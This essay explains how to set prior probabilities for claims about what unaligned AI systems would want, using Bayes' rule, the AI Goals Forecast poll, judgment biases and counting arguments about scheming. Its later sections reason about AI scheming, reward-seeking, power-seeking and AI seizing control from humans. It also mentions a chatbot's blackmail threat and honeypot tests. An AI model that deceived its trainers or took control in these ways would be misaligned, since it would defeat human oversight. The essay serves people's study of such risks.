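# Prior probabilities for claims about what unaligned AI systems would want

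## What it means to put a probability on an AI's motives

A prior probability, or prior, is the probability someone gives to a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. People who forecast the effects of advanced AI often need priors for claims about motives, such as that a future AI system would seek power or would want to keep some humans alive. They can't examine the system because nobody has built it, so they have to start from general considerations, such as how many different goals a system could have, which goals training tends to produce, and what humans and existing AI systems have turned out to want. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give each of these.

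### Unaligned systems and their goals

An unaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ significantly from those its developers intended, though usage varies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed survey of the research, defines misalignment more widely, to include any propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society. A prior about motives needs the narrower definition, because the wider one counts a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user as misaligned whether or not it had any goal that blackmail would serve.

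Saying that an AI "wants" something describes how it acts and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which aimed at checkmate in the sense that it calculated where each move might lead and favoured moves that fitted a plan ending in checkmate. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a similar test, under which a system shows goal-oriented behaviour if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. Most arguments about the motives of advanced AI systems assume that they will pass such a test, but whether they will is a separate question.

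An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction central to predicting AI behaviour. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that almost any final goal could in principle go with almost any level of intelligence, such as an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. But many different final goals would lead an intelligent agent to the same instrumental ones. An AI that wants sand counted next year has a reason to keep running until then and to stop anyone from changing its goal in the meantime.

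A forecaster with no idea of an AI's final goal can still give a fairly high probability to the claim that it would want to avoid being shut down, and a much lower one to any particular final goal. Some claims could describe either a final goal or a means to one. An AI might keep humans alive because it values living humans, or because it needs them for a while to run the power stations, and a reason to expect the first motive is hardly a reason to expect the second.

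### Why good behaviour leaves the motive open

Training adjusts an AI system over many trials toward behaviour that scores well. The score depends on what the system does and only indirectly on why, so several motives can produce the same behaviour in training.

Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still get through the level well, but it was not pursuing the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that a system can learn an unintended goal even if all the feedback it receives in training is correct.

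The coin agent was not hiding anything, but a more capable system might be. Scheming means behaving well in training to gain power later for one's own goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines at length how likely this is. In training, a competent schemer could look just like a system with the goals its developers intended, or like one that only wants a high score.

### Bayes' rule in odds and in bits

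A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

The condition can make a large difference to a probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), a randomly chosen American alive on January 1, 2000 had a 0.9% chance of dying that year, but an American aged 75 or over had an 8.2% chance.

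Bayes' rule connects the prior to the posterior, which is the probability after the evidence has come in. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the coin agent has learned either to go for the coin or to go to the end of the level, and an observer gives the second motive a probability of 20%, or odds of 1:4 (the numbers are invented for illustration). The observer first studies the training record, in which the agent picked up the coin every time. Both motives predict that record equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:4, however long the record is.

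Then someone moves the coin, and the agent runs past it. The observer puts the chance of this at 80% if the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, and at 10% if it was trying to reach the coin and missed it by mistake. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, part of an online guide to mathematics, explains that the same update becomes addition when evidence is measured in bits. One bit of evidence for a claim doubles its odds, and one bit against it halves them.

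| Step | Odds that the agent is after the end of the level | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 1:4 | −2 |
| Perfect training record | × 1 | 0 |
| Agent runs past the moved coin | × 8 | +3 |
| Posterior | 2:1 | +1 |

Bits also make the effect of a very low prior easy to see. In one of Arbital's examples, about 1 blood donor in 100,000 has HIV, which is a prior of roughly −16.6 bits. A positive result on the screening test is about 500 times more probable for a donor with the virus than for one without it, so it adds 9 bits. That leaves −7.6 bits, or odds of about 1:200, so even though the test is good, a donor who tests positive very probably doesn't have HIV.

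We have no known frequency for the motives of future AI systems, as we do for the blood donors, so a probability for a motive is a degree of belief. Some researchers would rather not state one. Uuk and colleagues instead grade the quality and direction of the evidence, because they think exact probabilities could be hard to justify. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, under conditions described below, but admits that the figure comes from the gut. He argues that giving a loose number sharpens debate and forces the person who gives it to weigh all the considerations together. That seems right, provided nobody mistakes the number for a measurement.

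### Why so much depends on the prior

In much of everyday forecasting, the prior soon stops mattering as evidence comes in. Suppose one forecaster starts at even odds on a claim and another starts at 1:1,024, a gap of ten bits. After twenty bits of evidence for the claim, both are above 99.9%. After only two bits, the first is at 80% and the second at 0.4%. The gap is ten bits in both cases, but with only two bits of evidence their answers still depend mostly on their priors.

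Claims about the motives of future AI are much closer to the two-bit case, partly because the systems do not exist yet and evidence from their predecessors may not carry over. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of properties that could contribute to a loss of human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated none of the studies highly on whether its findings would hold outside the experimental setting. The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier and were already behind the frontier when the review appeared. The reviewers warn that weak evidence at one level of capability does not limit what may be true at a higher one.

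The other reason is that good behaviour may have more than one cause. As Carlsmith points out, schemers would pretend to be aligned on the tests that developers design to reveal motives. If a competent schemer would pass a test about as often as an aligned system, a pass gives developers almost no evidence about which one they have. Moving the coin was informative because the two motives would lead to different behaviour, and the agent had no reason to disguise its motive.

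Researchers can disagree about the likelihoods for AI motives as well as the priors. Two researchers can watch the same test and disagree about how often a schemer would have passed it. In an ordinary experiment, people with different priors can often agree on the likelihoods, because these follow from known frequencies or from logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this among the main attractions of Bayes' theorem, since any remaining disagreement must then be about the priors.

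### Broad claims and detailed ones

One broad claim is that an advanced AI will want something its developers did not intend. A narrower claim is that this unintended goal will have something to do with humans. A still narrower claim is that it will involve keeping some humans alive, and the narrowest is that it will involve preserving them in a reserve, as people do with wildlife. Each claim implies all the broader ones, so it cannot be more probable than any of them.

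Someone can be confident that an AI would have the wrong goals and still have almost no idea what those goals would be. MIRI thinks a superintelligent AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and expects them to be unpredictable stand-ins for whatever training rewarded. Karnofsky expects unintended aims by default but finds it extremely hard to know what they would be. He mentions power and resources, or "digital representations of human approval", as possibilities and suspects some mixture.

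One argument supports both halves of these positions, though they may look evasive. According to Karnofsky, almost any ambitious aim could lead a sufficiently capable system to behave well in training, because good behavior would be the best way to pursue that aim for the time being. If so, there are a great many alternatives to the intended goal, which raises the probability that the system ends up with one of them but lowers the probability of any particular one.

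Claims about an AI's motives can be less specific than they sound. Scheming, for example, is an instrumental strategy that leaves the final goal almost entirely open. A forecaster could accept a 25% probability of scheming and still give a tiny probability to each final goal a schemer might have.

### The probability of a motive, given that the AI is unaligned

The probability that an AI is unaligned is one number. The probability that it has a certain motive, given that it is unaligned, is another. They combine by multiplication:

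P(unaligned and has the motive) = P(unaligned) × P(has the motive, given unaligned).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one forecaster thinks an advanced AI is 40% likely to be unaligned, and that an unaligned AI is 5% likely to want to preserve some humans. Another forecaster says 4% and 50%. Both give a 2% chance of an unaligned AI that wants to preserve some humans, though they disagree widely about the two figures behind it. News of a better training method might halve the first forecaster's 40%, but it would not change the 5% unless the method also changed which kinds of failure remained.

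Most disputes over specific motives concern the probability that an AI would have a given motive if it were unaligned. People who disagree about whether alignment will succeed can debate that probability without first settling how likely an unaligned AI is.

Published probabilities are often conditional on something other than the system being unaligned, so a reader has to convert them. Carlsmith gives a 25% probability of scheming for a system that is somewhat better than human level, coherently goal-directed, and situationally aware, meaning that it understands that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. He also assumes that developers train it with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks, but he does not assume that it is unaligned. If every schemer counts as unaligned and a forecaster thinks half of such systems would be unaligned, the probability that an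 unaligned one schemes is 0.25 / 0.5, or 50%. If the forecaster thinks 80% would be unaligned, it is about 31%.

The words "to a degree that matters" also affect the second number. A system that cares about people but has a somewhat distorted idea of what is good for them might count as unaligned. A forecaster who includes such near misses should give a higher probability to "it would want to keep some humans alive" than one who considers only systems like the sand-counter, whose goals are remote from anything human. If one person says 30% and another says 1%, they may be picturing different failures, and it helps to check this before arguing over the figure.

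## Stating the claim and listing its rivals

The first step in setting a prior is to state the claim precisely enough that people could agree on what would make it true. "The AI will care about its score" is too vague, because an AI might want a high score for its own sake, as a way to stay in use, or only during training, and it would later behave quite differently in each case. A forecaster has to specify which AI the claim is about, at what point in its training or deployment, and what behaviour would count as confirming it. The next step is to list the other motives the AI might have instead, because the claim can only have the probability left over after those motives are assigned theirs.

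Daniel Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* (2025) does this for a single imaginary system. It accompanies AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues had posted an earlier version, *What goals will AIs have?*, a month before to collect objections.

### Which system, and when

The system is Agent-3, which a company in the scenario trains around 2027. It reads text and screenshots, operates a computer and works mostly on AI research. Most of its training is reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and an automated process scores the results. The company also trains it to follow a written specification of how it should behave, but puts about 95% of its research effort and experimental computing power into making it more capable. Agent-3 knows that it is an AI in training, and it understands what people mean at least as well as a human does.

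The probabilities depend on the training setup. One commenter on *What goals will AIs have?* argued that a little more training in following instructions, across a wider range of situations, might make instruction-following the AI's dominant goal. Another thought that if more than 90% of the computing power for training went into reinforcement learning, the AI would learn to exploit most errors in the scoring, which would favour reward-seeking and similar motives.

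A third commenter asked about the developers, who would probably notice an AI that cheated for a higher score and have good reason to correct it, but might miss a growing desire for power. A co-author first replied that the list described the default outcome, before any such correction, then added that this was too simple because the post was partly about the outcome after correction. A forecaster could reasonably give reward-seeking a much higher probability on the first reading than on the second.

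The claim also depends on when the AIs' goals are assessed. One reader expected that in the long run the surviving AIs would be the ones that tried to survive, whatever they had wanted at first. The reply was that AIs will probably be able to lock in their own values within a few years, and that the question is about their goals at that point.

Kokotajlo also judges an AI's goals by its choices, which may not match the goals it would sincerely report. He compares such an AI to a company that justifies every decision by its humanitarian mission but picks the most profitable option whenever the mission leaves room for argument. Choices are the better standard for a forecast because they will affect people and someone could eventually check them.

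### Six candidate motives

Agent-3 might adopt the goals in its written specification. This is the most straightforward outcome, since the company uses the specification in training. But the people and AI models that score its behaviour will sometimes reward things the specification forbids, such as seeming honest without being honest, and this will train the AI away from the specified goals.

Agent-3 might instead adopt the goals its developers had in mind, even where the document fails to express them. Any long specification will have gaps and unintended consequences, as legal codes do, and Agent-3 could usually tell what the writers meant. However, it could understand an intention without sharing it. The company's hundreds of employees may also have different intentions, and the document affects the scoring much more directly than their intentions do.

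Another possibility is a distorted version of either. Training for helpfulness might remove a principle that makes the AI less helpful, such as stopping to ask whether each task serves some unethical scheme. A principle against threatening to kill users would easily survive, since following it doesn't make the AI less helpful. Training could also keep a principle but loosen its meaning, until "always be honest" permits statements that are true but misleading. The main doubt is whether an AI that had gone wrong would still think in terms of its specification.

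One simple argument for reward-seeking is that an AI that aims at anything other than a high score will sometimes score lower in training than it could have, and training will correct the difference. Kokotajlo gives several replies. Such occasions might be rare, and training doesn't go on forever. Few humans are obsessed with their own reinforcement, though drug addicts are perhaps the closest case. Developers might catch a reward-seeker with a honeypot, a staged situation in which breaking the rules earns a high score. It's also unclear how a reward-seeker would behave once nobody was scoring it.

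The AI might also come to want a proxy, meaning something that was correlated with a high score in training, like the corner of a maze where one experimental agent had always found cheese. If Agent-3 had played thousands of video games in training, it might like to see score counters go up, and a counter in its office chat software could distract it from its work. The same entry on the list includes knowledge, resources and other things that help with almost any task, if the AI comes to want them for their own sake. But the intended goals were also correlated with a high score, so a forecaster who favours proxies has to explain why the AI would learn a proxy instead.

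Everything else goes under "other". The AI might take its goals from science fiction in its training text, or reason its way to its own moral view. It might discover an objective morality, if there is one, or settle on whatever goal is simplest. Most possible goals belong in this category, as Kokotajlo notes, but it is hard to tell a plausible story for most of them individually.

### Weighted and if-else mixtures

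An AI could have several of these motives. In a weighted mixture, it cares about all of them at once and trades them off, like someone who gives 10% of their income to charity and keeps the rest. In an if-else mixture, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others. Kokotajlo, for example, imagines an Agent-3 that thinks of itself as following its specification but has persuaded itself that the best way to do so is usually to seek reward. It does whatever scores well in 95% of situations and obeys the specification in the other 5%, where the specification plainly forbids or requires something.

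An if-else mixture is harder to detect. A company that weighed profit against disaster relief would give something to relief every year, but one that pursued profit unless a disaster struck nearby would give nothing in most years, and observers might not learn of the exception until one did. Similarly, "the AI wants reward" could be true in every situation anyone had tested and false when the AI had a chance to seize power.

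### The poll

Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated the probability that each motive would "feature prominently" in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. They also sent the document, without their own answers, to several language models. Kokotajlo advises readers not to take the models' answers seriously, because the way a question is asked can easily sway them.

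| Motive | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Distorted version of these | 70% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% | 20% | 55% | 60% |
| Proxies, including power and resources | 50% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
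| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% | 15% | 35% | 10% |
| Total of the six | 260% | 250% | 250% | 180% | 290% | 230% |
| If-else mixture | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 75% | none given |
| Weighted mixture | 40% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 80% | none given |

The three people had worked on the same scenario and had the same arguments, yet their probabilities for reward-seeking were 50%, 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo's even odds and Larsen's odds of 1:19 differ by a little over four bits.

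### From overlapping motives to exclusive ones

The totals come to more than 100% because an AI can have several of these motives at once. If it cares about both its specification and its score, both rows are true. The total of the six rows is the expected number of prominent motives, which is 2.6 for Kokotajlo and 2.5 for Larsen and Lifland.

Dividing everything by 2.6 would turn Kokotajlo's 50% for reward-seeking into 19%, which is neither his probability that the AI seeks reward (50%) nor his probability that it seeks reward above all else (which he didn't give). Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of two motives (the numbers are invented). If the motives always occur together, there is a 60% chance of both and a 40% chance of neither. If at least one is always present, there is a 20% chance of both and a 40% chance of each alone. Rescaling gives 50% for each motive in both cases, so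 the result doesn't distinguish between them.

The poll sets some limits on the overlap. Kokotajlo gave 50% to reward and 70% to a distorted specification, so he must think there is at least a 20% chance that both will be prominent. The chance that reward is prominent and a distorted specification isn't could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

A forecaster's probabilities should add up to 100% when exactly one of the options can be true. Listing every combination of motives would meet this condition, but six motives that may each be present or absent make 64 combinations. It is easier to name a situation in which the motives conflict and ask which would prevail, allowing "no single one" as an answer. Someone who gives reward-seeking a 50% chance of being prominent might decide that it would prevail in 20% of all cases and lose to another motive in 30%. The 20% can then go on a list of exclusive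 options.

When the options are exclusive, rescaling is the right way to account for new information. Suppose the same forecaster gives 20% to reward, 30% to the intended goals and 50% to everything else. If the AI turns out to be unaligned, the 30% drops out, and the probability of reward becomes 20/70, or about 29%. Rescaling the poll's figures this way would make no sense, because an AI could have some of the intended goals and still be unaligned.

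### How the list changes the answers

The probabilities a forecaster assigns also depend on which alternatives the forecaster sees written down. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave college students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each would cause. One group saw six named causes, such as battery and fuel problems, and a catch-all for everything else. Two other groups saw the catch-all and only three of the named causes.

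*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that students with the full diagram gave the catch-all 7.8%. For the group whose diagram left out the starter, the ignition and mischief, the catch-all should have risen to 46.8% to include those three causes. It only doubled, and the remaining 30 points or so went to the causes still listed. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. The 1978 study also found that a cause seemed more important when the researchers split it into two branches.

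Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained results like these by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different figures. Naming the possibilities that a hypothesis includes, which they call unpacking it, tends to raise its judged probability. Unpacking its rivals tends to lower it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence a person sees for A, and s(B) is the same for the alternative, then

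judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The distortion arises when the alternative is just "not A", because people tend to see less support for a group of unnamed alternatives than for the same alternatives judged separately. Suppose there are four exclusive motives, each with a support of 1 (again, invented numbers). For each motive, the other three should have a combined support of 3, so each should get 1/4, or 25%. If people see only half the support for the other three when they are unnamed, they give each motive 1/2.5, or 40%, and the four probabilities add up to 160%.

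Physicians came close to that figure in an experiment reported in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995). Each of 52 doctors judged the probability of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The average judgments added up to 164%. When medical students judged two outcomes for the same patient, leaving hospital alive or dying there, the total was 99%.

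Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 59 doctors to estimate the probabilities of different diagnoses for a woman with abdominal pain. Doctors whose list had two diagnoses gave 50% to "none of the above". Doctors whose list had three more gave a combined 69% to those three and "none of the above". Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

The doctors' total of 164% must be a mistake, because only one of the four outcomes could happen. Kokotajlo allowed the motives to overlap, so his total of 260% could validly exceed 100%. But he and his colleagues also judged each motive in turn, and nobody can tell from the totals how much comes from overlap and how much from neglecting the alternatives.

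Evidence that fits every possibility makes the bias worse. Koehler and colleagues asked people how likely it was that a student was majoring in each of four social sciences. The probabilities added up to more when the student had taken statistics, which suits all four subjects, than when the student had taken French literature. Good behaviour in training likewise fits most of the candidate motives, so someone who considers them one at a time may become more confident in each.

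Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people neglect the catch-all largely because the missing possibilities don't come to mind, and partly because the categories are unclear. In the experiments reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

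Forecasters of AI motives are in a worse position than the mechanics, because they have never seen a system like Agent-3 go wrong. Their categories are also less clear. An AI that has loosened its idea of honesty because that scored better could belong under either the distorted specification or proxies. One reader of *What goals will AIs have?* gave the post to OpenAI's o1-pro model, which suggested several additions, including one entry for self-preservation and power-seeking and another for an AI with no stable goal. Adding either would probably have reduced the probability assigned to the other rows.

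The three people in the poll gave "other" 50%, 90% and 50%, so they don't seem to have ignored the catch-all. The language models' figures for it ranged from 10% to 35%, which looks more like the students' answers about the car, although nobody knows the right figure.

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. That is good advice for AI motives too, but a longer list isn't always fairer. A forecaster who splits reward-seeking into five varieties and leaves every rival whole will probably give reward-seeking too high a probability. It helps to estimate the probability of "something else" before looking at the named options, and then to repeat the exercise with a list divided differently. If reward-seeking gets 30% on one list and 15% on the other, there is little reason to trust either figure to within a few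 points.

### The grader claim

An invented example, the grader claim, shows what these steps involve in practice:

*An unaligned AI trained mainly by reinforcement learning wants high marks from whatever grades it, and would take control from humans to secure them.*

The case for it is easy to state. Training favours whatever earns marks, and an AI that cared about nothing else would have a reason to stop people from ever lowering them. "Unaligned" and "trained mainly by reinforcement learning" are conditions, so the claim leaves open how likely such an AI is. But it does make several separate assumptions about one:

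- The AI has goals steady enough to guide its behaviour in new situations.
- It wants high marks as a final goal. A schemer also tries to get high marks, but only as a means to power.
- It still wants marks after training, from whatever is grading it then. It could instead go on doing the kind of thing that used to score well, without caring whether anyone was scoring.
- It cares about marks far into the future, and not just for the task in hand.
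- It expects to secure more marks by taking control than by continuing to please its graders, and no other goal or principle holds it back.

"Would take control" also needs a condition, because an AI with no chance of success might never try. The sensible reading is "would take control if it had a good chance of succeeding", which keeps the claim about the AI's motives rather than its abilities. The rival claims differ on what the AI would do with that chance.

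| Motive that prevails | What the AI would do if it could safely take control |
| --- | --- |
| Marks, as in the grader claim | Take control and use it to keep its marks high |
| Marks, but only for the current task, or within a rule against seizing power | Carry on earning marks |
| A distorted version of its instructions | Refuse, or take control for what it regards as people's good |
| A proxy, such as resources | Probably take control, and keep earning marks only if that helped |
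| A goal unrelated to the scoring, such as one from fiction | Probably take control and lose interest in marks |
| No single motive | Vary with the circumstances |
| Something else | Unknown |

An AI with a mixture of motives goes in the row for the motive that determines whether it would seize power. Kokotajlo's if-else AI, which follows its specification where that is explicit and otherwise seeks reward, belongs in the second row if the specification plainly forbids seizing power.

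The poll can only set an upper limit on the probability of the grader claim. If the claim is true of an unaligned Agent-3, reward features prominently in its behaviour. So the probability of the claim, given that the AI is unaligned, can't exceed the probability of prominent reward-seeking divided by the probability that the AI is unaligned. If all three forecasters thought Agent-3 was 80% likely to be unaligned (an invented figure), the limit would be about 63% for Kokotajlo, 25% for Lifland and 6% for Larsen. How far below the limit each forecaster's probability should be depends on the other assumptions, especially whether the AI would care about marks beyond the current task and whether anything would hold it back.

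## Counting the possible goals

After listing the rival motives, a forecaster has to assign each one a probability. The simplest method is to treat every possible goal as equally probable and count. If a thousand goals would lead an AI to act in a certain way and only one wouldn't, the act looks almost certain. Much of the worry about scheming rests on a counting argument like this. But people can count goals in many ways, and the answer depends on which way they choose.

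### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith illustrates the argument with an AI that is rewarded for collecting gold coins. Among the models that score well in training, one that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal: gold coins, something that nearly always comes with gold coins, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as behaving well now is a good way to get power later. So more possible schemers than non-schemers score well, and, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

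A cruder argument is that most possible goals are bad, so an AI will probably end up with a bad one. Carlsmith compares this to saying that it will be very hard to build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, which ignores that manufacturers don't arrange the parts at random. His own version is harder to dismiss because it counts only the models that score highly in training.

Even so, he doesn't rely on what he calls the strict counting argument, which moves directly from "there are more schemers" to "expect a schemer". It assumes training is equally likely to produce any of the high-scoring models, but training might favour one class of them. Suppose Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Bob may still go to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might do better to spread their probability evenly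 over cuisines than over restaurants.

Training could also overcome a very lopsided count. In a hypothetical example, Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one, so the prior is 100 bits in favour of scheming. Training uses gradient descent, which changes a neural network's parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) in small steps that improve its score. If each step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps that select against schemers would cancel this advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. But the steps would have to select against schemers, which also score well.

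Carlsmith endorses a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so without a specific reason to think training avoids schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters in this version. A model could also behave well in training because it wanted the lab's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith doesn't give that possibility similar weight, because only one odd goal leads to it. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, but it is the one that persuades him, and a decent part of his 25% comes from this sort of reasoning. He also worries that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him take it so seriously.

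Strict counting would give the grader claim almost no probability, because wanting marks for their own sake is only one of an enormous number of goals that could produce the same behaviour in training.

### The comparison with memorisation

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues that the same reasoning gives a false answer about neural networks in general. A network that has fitted its training examples could do anything on other examples, and nearly all of those possibilities are wrong. Counting them would therefore lead us to expect networks to memorise their training data and fail on everything else.

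Belrose and Pope count the possibilities for a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, and the training set had 992 problems. The number of ways to answer all 100 million problems while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits. The share of these that also gets at least half of the other problems right was too small for the software they used to calculate. But networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

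Tom Goldstein and colleagues found that networks can represent the bad solutions, which rules out one possible explanation for why training avoids them. They trained networks to fit the training data but do badly on everything else, and the parameters of these networks were usually quite close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. In one case ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, although some nearby solutions scored under 53%, where guessing would score 50%. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like a random draw from the networks that fit the data. They put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is more than eight bits below Carlsmith's 25%, though his figure is for a more specific kind of system.

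Replying in the comments on the essay, Carlsmith agreed that hazy counting would have led people to take memorisation seriously before they saw the evidence, and he thought that would have been reasonable. If Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, learning that he played golf last week is little help in guessing which restaurant he chose. To draw a conclusion about scheming from the evidence on memorisation, someone has to name the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. A schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, so it isn't obviously like a network that has merely memorised. Simplicity is one candidate, but schemers might have the simpler goals.

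Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope should not have counted functions, meaning complete lists of answers, because many different programs or parameter settings can produce the same list. Another commenter gave the example of a network that can hold one megabyte of program. If memorising the data takes up half of that, the remaining 4 million bits can take any values without affecting performance in training, which makes 2^4,000,000 programs that memorise. A simple rule might need only a kilobyte, which leaves 7,992,000 spare bits and makes 2^7,992,000 programs that generalise. By this count, far more programs generalise than memorise.

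This answers the comparison with memorisation, but it doesn't show that a count of programs would favour schemers. Hubinger thinks researchers don't yet understand the space of real network parameters well enough to do such a count. Belrose replied that a correct count would weight parameter settings by how likely training is to start from them, which would no longer be an appeal to indifference. The disagreement had narrowed by this point, since neither would give equal weight to every function.

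The coin agent is a small test of which rule an AI learns when many fit its training. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. A huge number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agent didn't learn any of them. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that this carries over to more capable systems, because the coin agent couldn't scheme. An AI that understood its training could score well with any long-term goal, so moving the coin would not rule any out.

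Networks also generalise well partly because developers have learned how to fix them when they don't. If a model fails on new data, developers can collect more varied examples and train it again. But they have to notice the failure first, and that would be much harder with a motive that had no visible effect during testing. So success at addition is evidence against equal weights, but only weak evidence about which motives training favours.

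### Whether an AI has a goal to count

Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI would have a goal separate from its behaviour. They describe goal realism as the view that an inner goal explains an AI's behaviour, as if the AI had a slot for a goal and general machinery for achieving whatever was in the slot. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that training produces many habits that different situations trigger, and that a "goal" is just a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. They think a separate slot is unlikely because machinery that could serve any goal is inefficient, and training usually does better by specialising.

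They add that even an explicit objective inside a system may not act like a goal. Imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it would probably pick one that exploited a flaw in the scoring, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the administrators to stop all surgery.

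Belrose later explained that this was a fallback argument that matters only to someone who still accepts some form of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply indifference only to the variables that explain the others. On his view, if goals explain behaviour, a forecaster could spread probability evenly over goals but not over answers to addition problems, and the comparison with memorisation would fail.

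Carlsmith replied that people clearly do have goals of the relevant sort. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and have worked out that flying will get them there. If AIs plan in this way, their goals are real enough for the argument. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if AIs have goals only in a thin sense. His 25% probability of scheming assumes that the AI is coherently goal-directed, so doubts about whether AIs will be like that should lower the overall probability of scheming more than they lower his conditional estimate.

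### Bertrand's paradox

The principle of indifference underlies these disputes. It assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Belrose and Pope point out that it works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Someone who applied the principle to every angle at which a die could come to rest would expect it to balance on a corner much more often than it does.

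Bertrand's paradox is a purely geometrical example. It involves an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle, and a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) drawn at random. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

One way to choose a chord is to pick its two ends at random on the circle. We can then turn the triangle so that one corner is at one end of the chord. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.

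Another way is to pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The sides of the triangle are half a radius from the centre, and any chord closer than that is longer than a side. The point is equally likely to be in the inner or outer half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

One can also pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint is inside a smaller circle with half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

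All three calculations are correct and concern the same set of chords. They differ because spreading probability evenly over distances from the centre doesn't spread it evenly over area, as there is more area further out. The question has a single answer only when somebody says how the chord is drawn. For an AI's goals, the equivalent would be a description of how training produces them.

### Dividing the grader claim's rivals

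The forecaster can also divide the possibilities for the grader claim in several ways, give each possibility equal weight, and get a different answer each time.

| How the forecaster divides the possibilities | Share for the grader claim |
| --- | --- |
| The claim is true, or it is false | 1/2, or 50% |
| The AI would take control for marks, would take control for another reason, or wouldn't take control | 1/3, or 33% |
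| The seven possibilities for which motive prevails, with marks as one of them | 1/7, or 14% |
| The same seven, with marks split according to whether people, another AI or an automatic test gives them | 3/9, or 33% |
| The same seven, with "a goal unrelated to the scoring" split into 1,000 particular goals | 1/1,006, or 0.1% |

The odds range from 1:1 to 1:1,005, a difference of ten bits, and the calculation uses no evidence about AI. A forecaster could get almost any answer by splitting the rows they wanted to make more probable.

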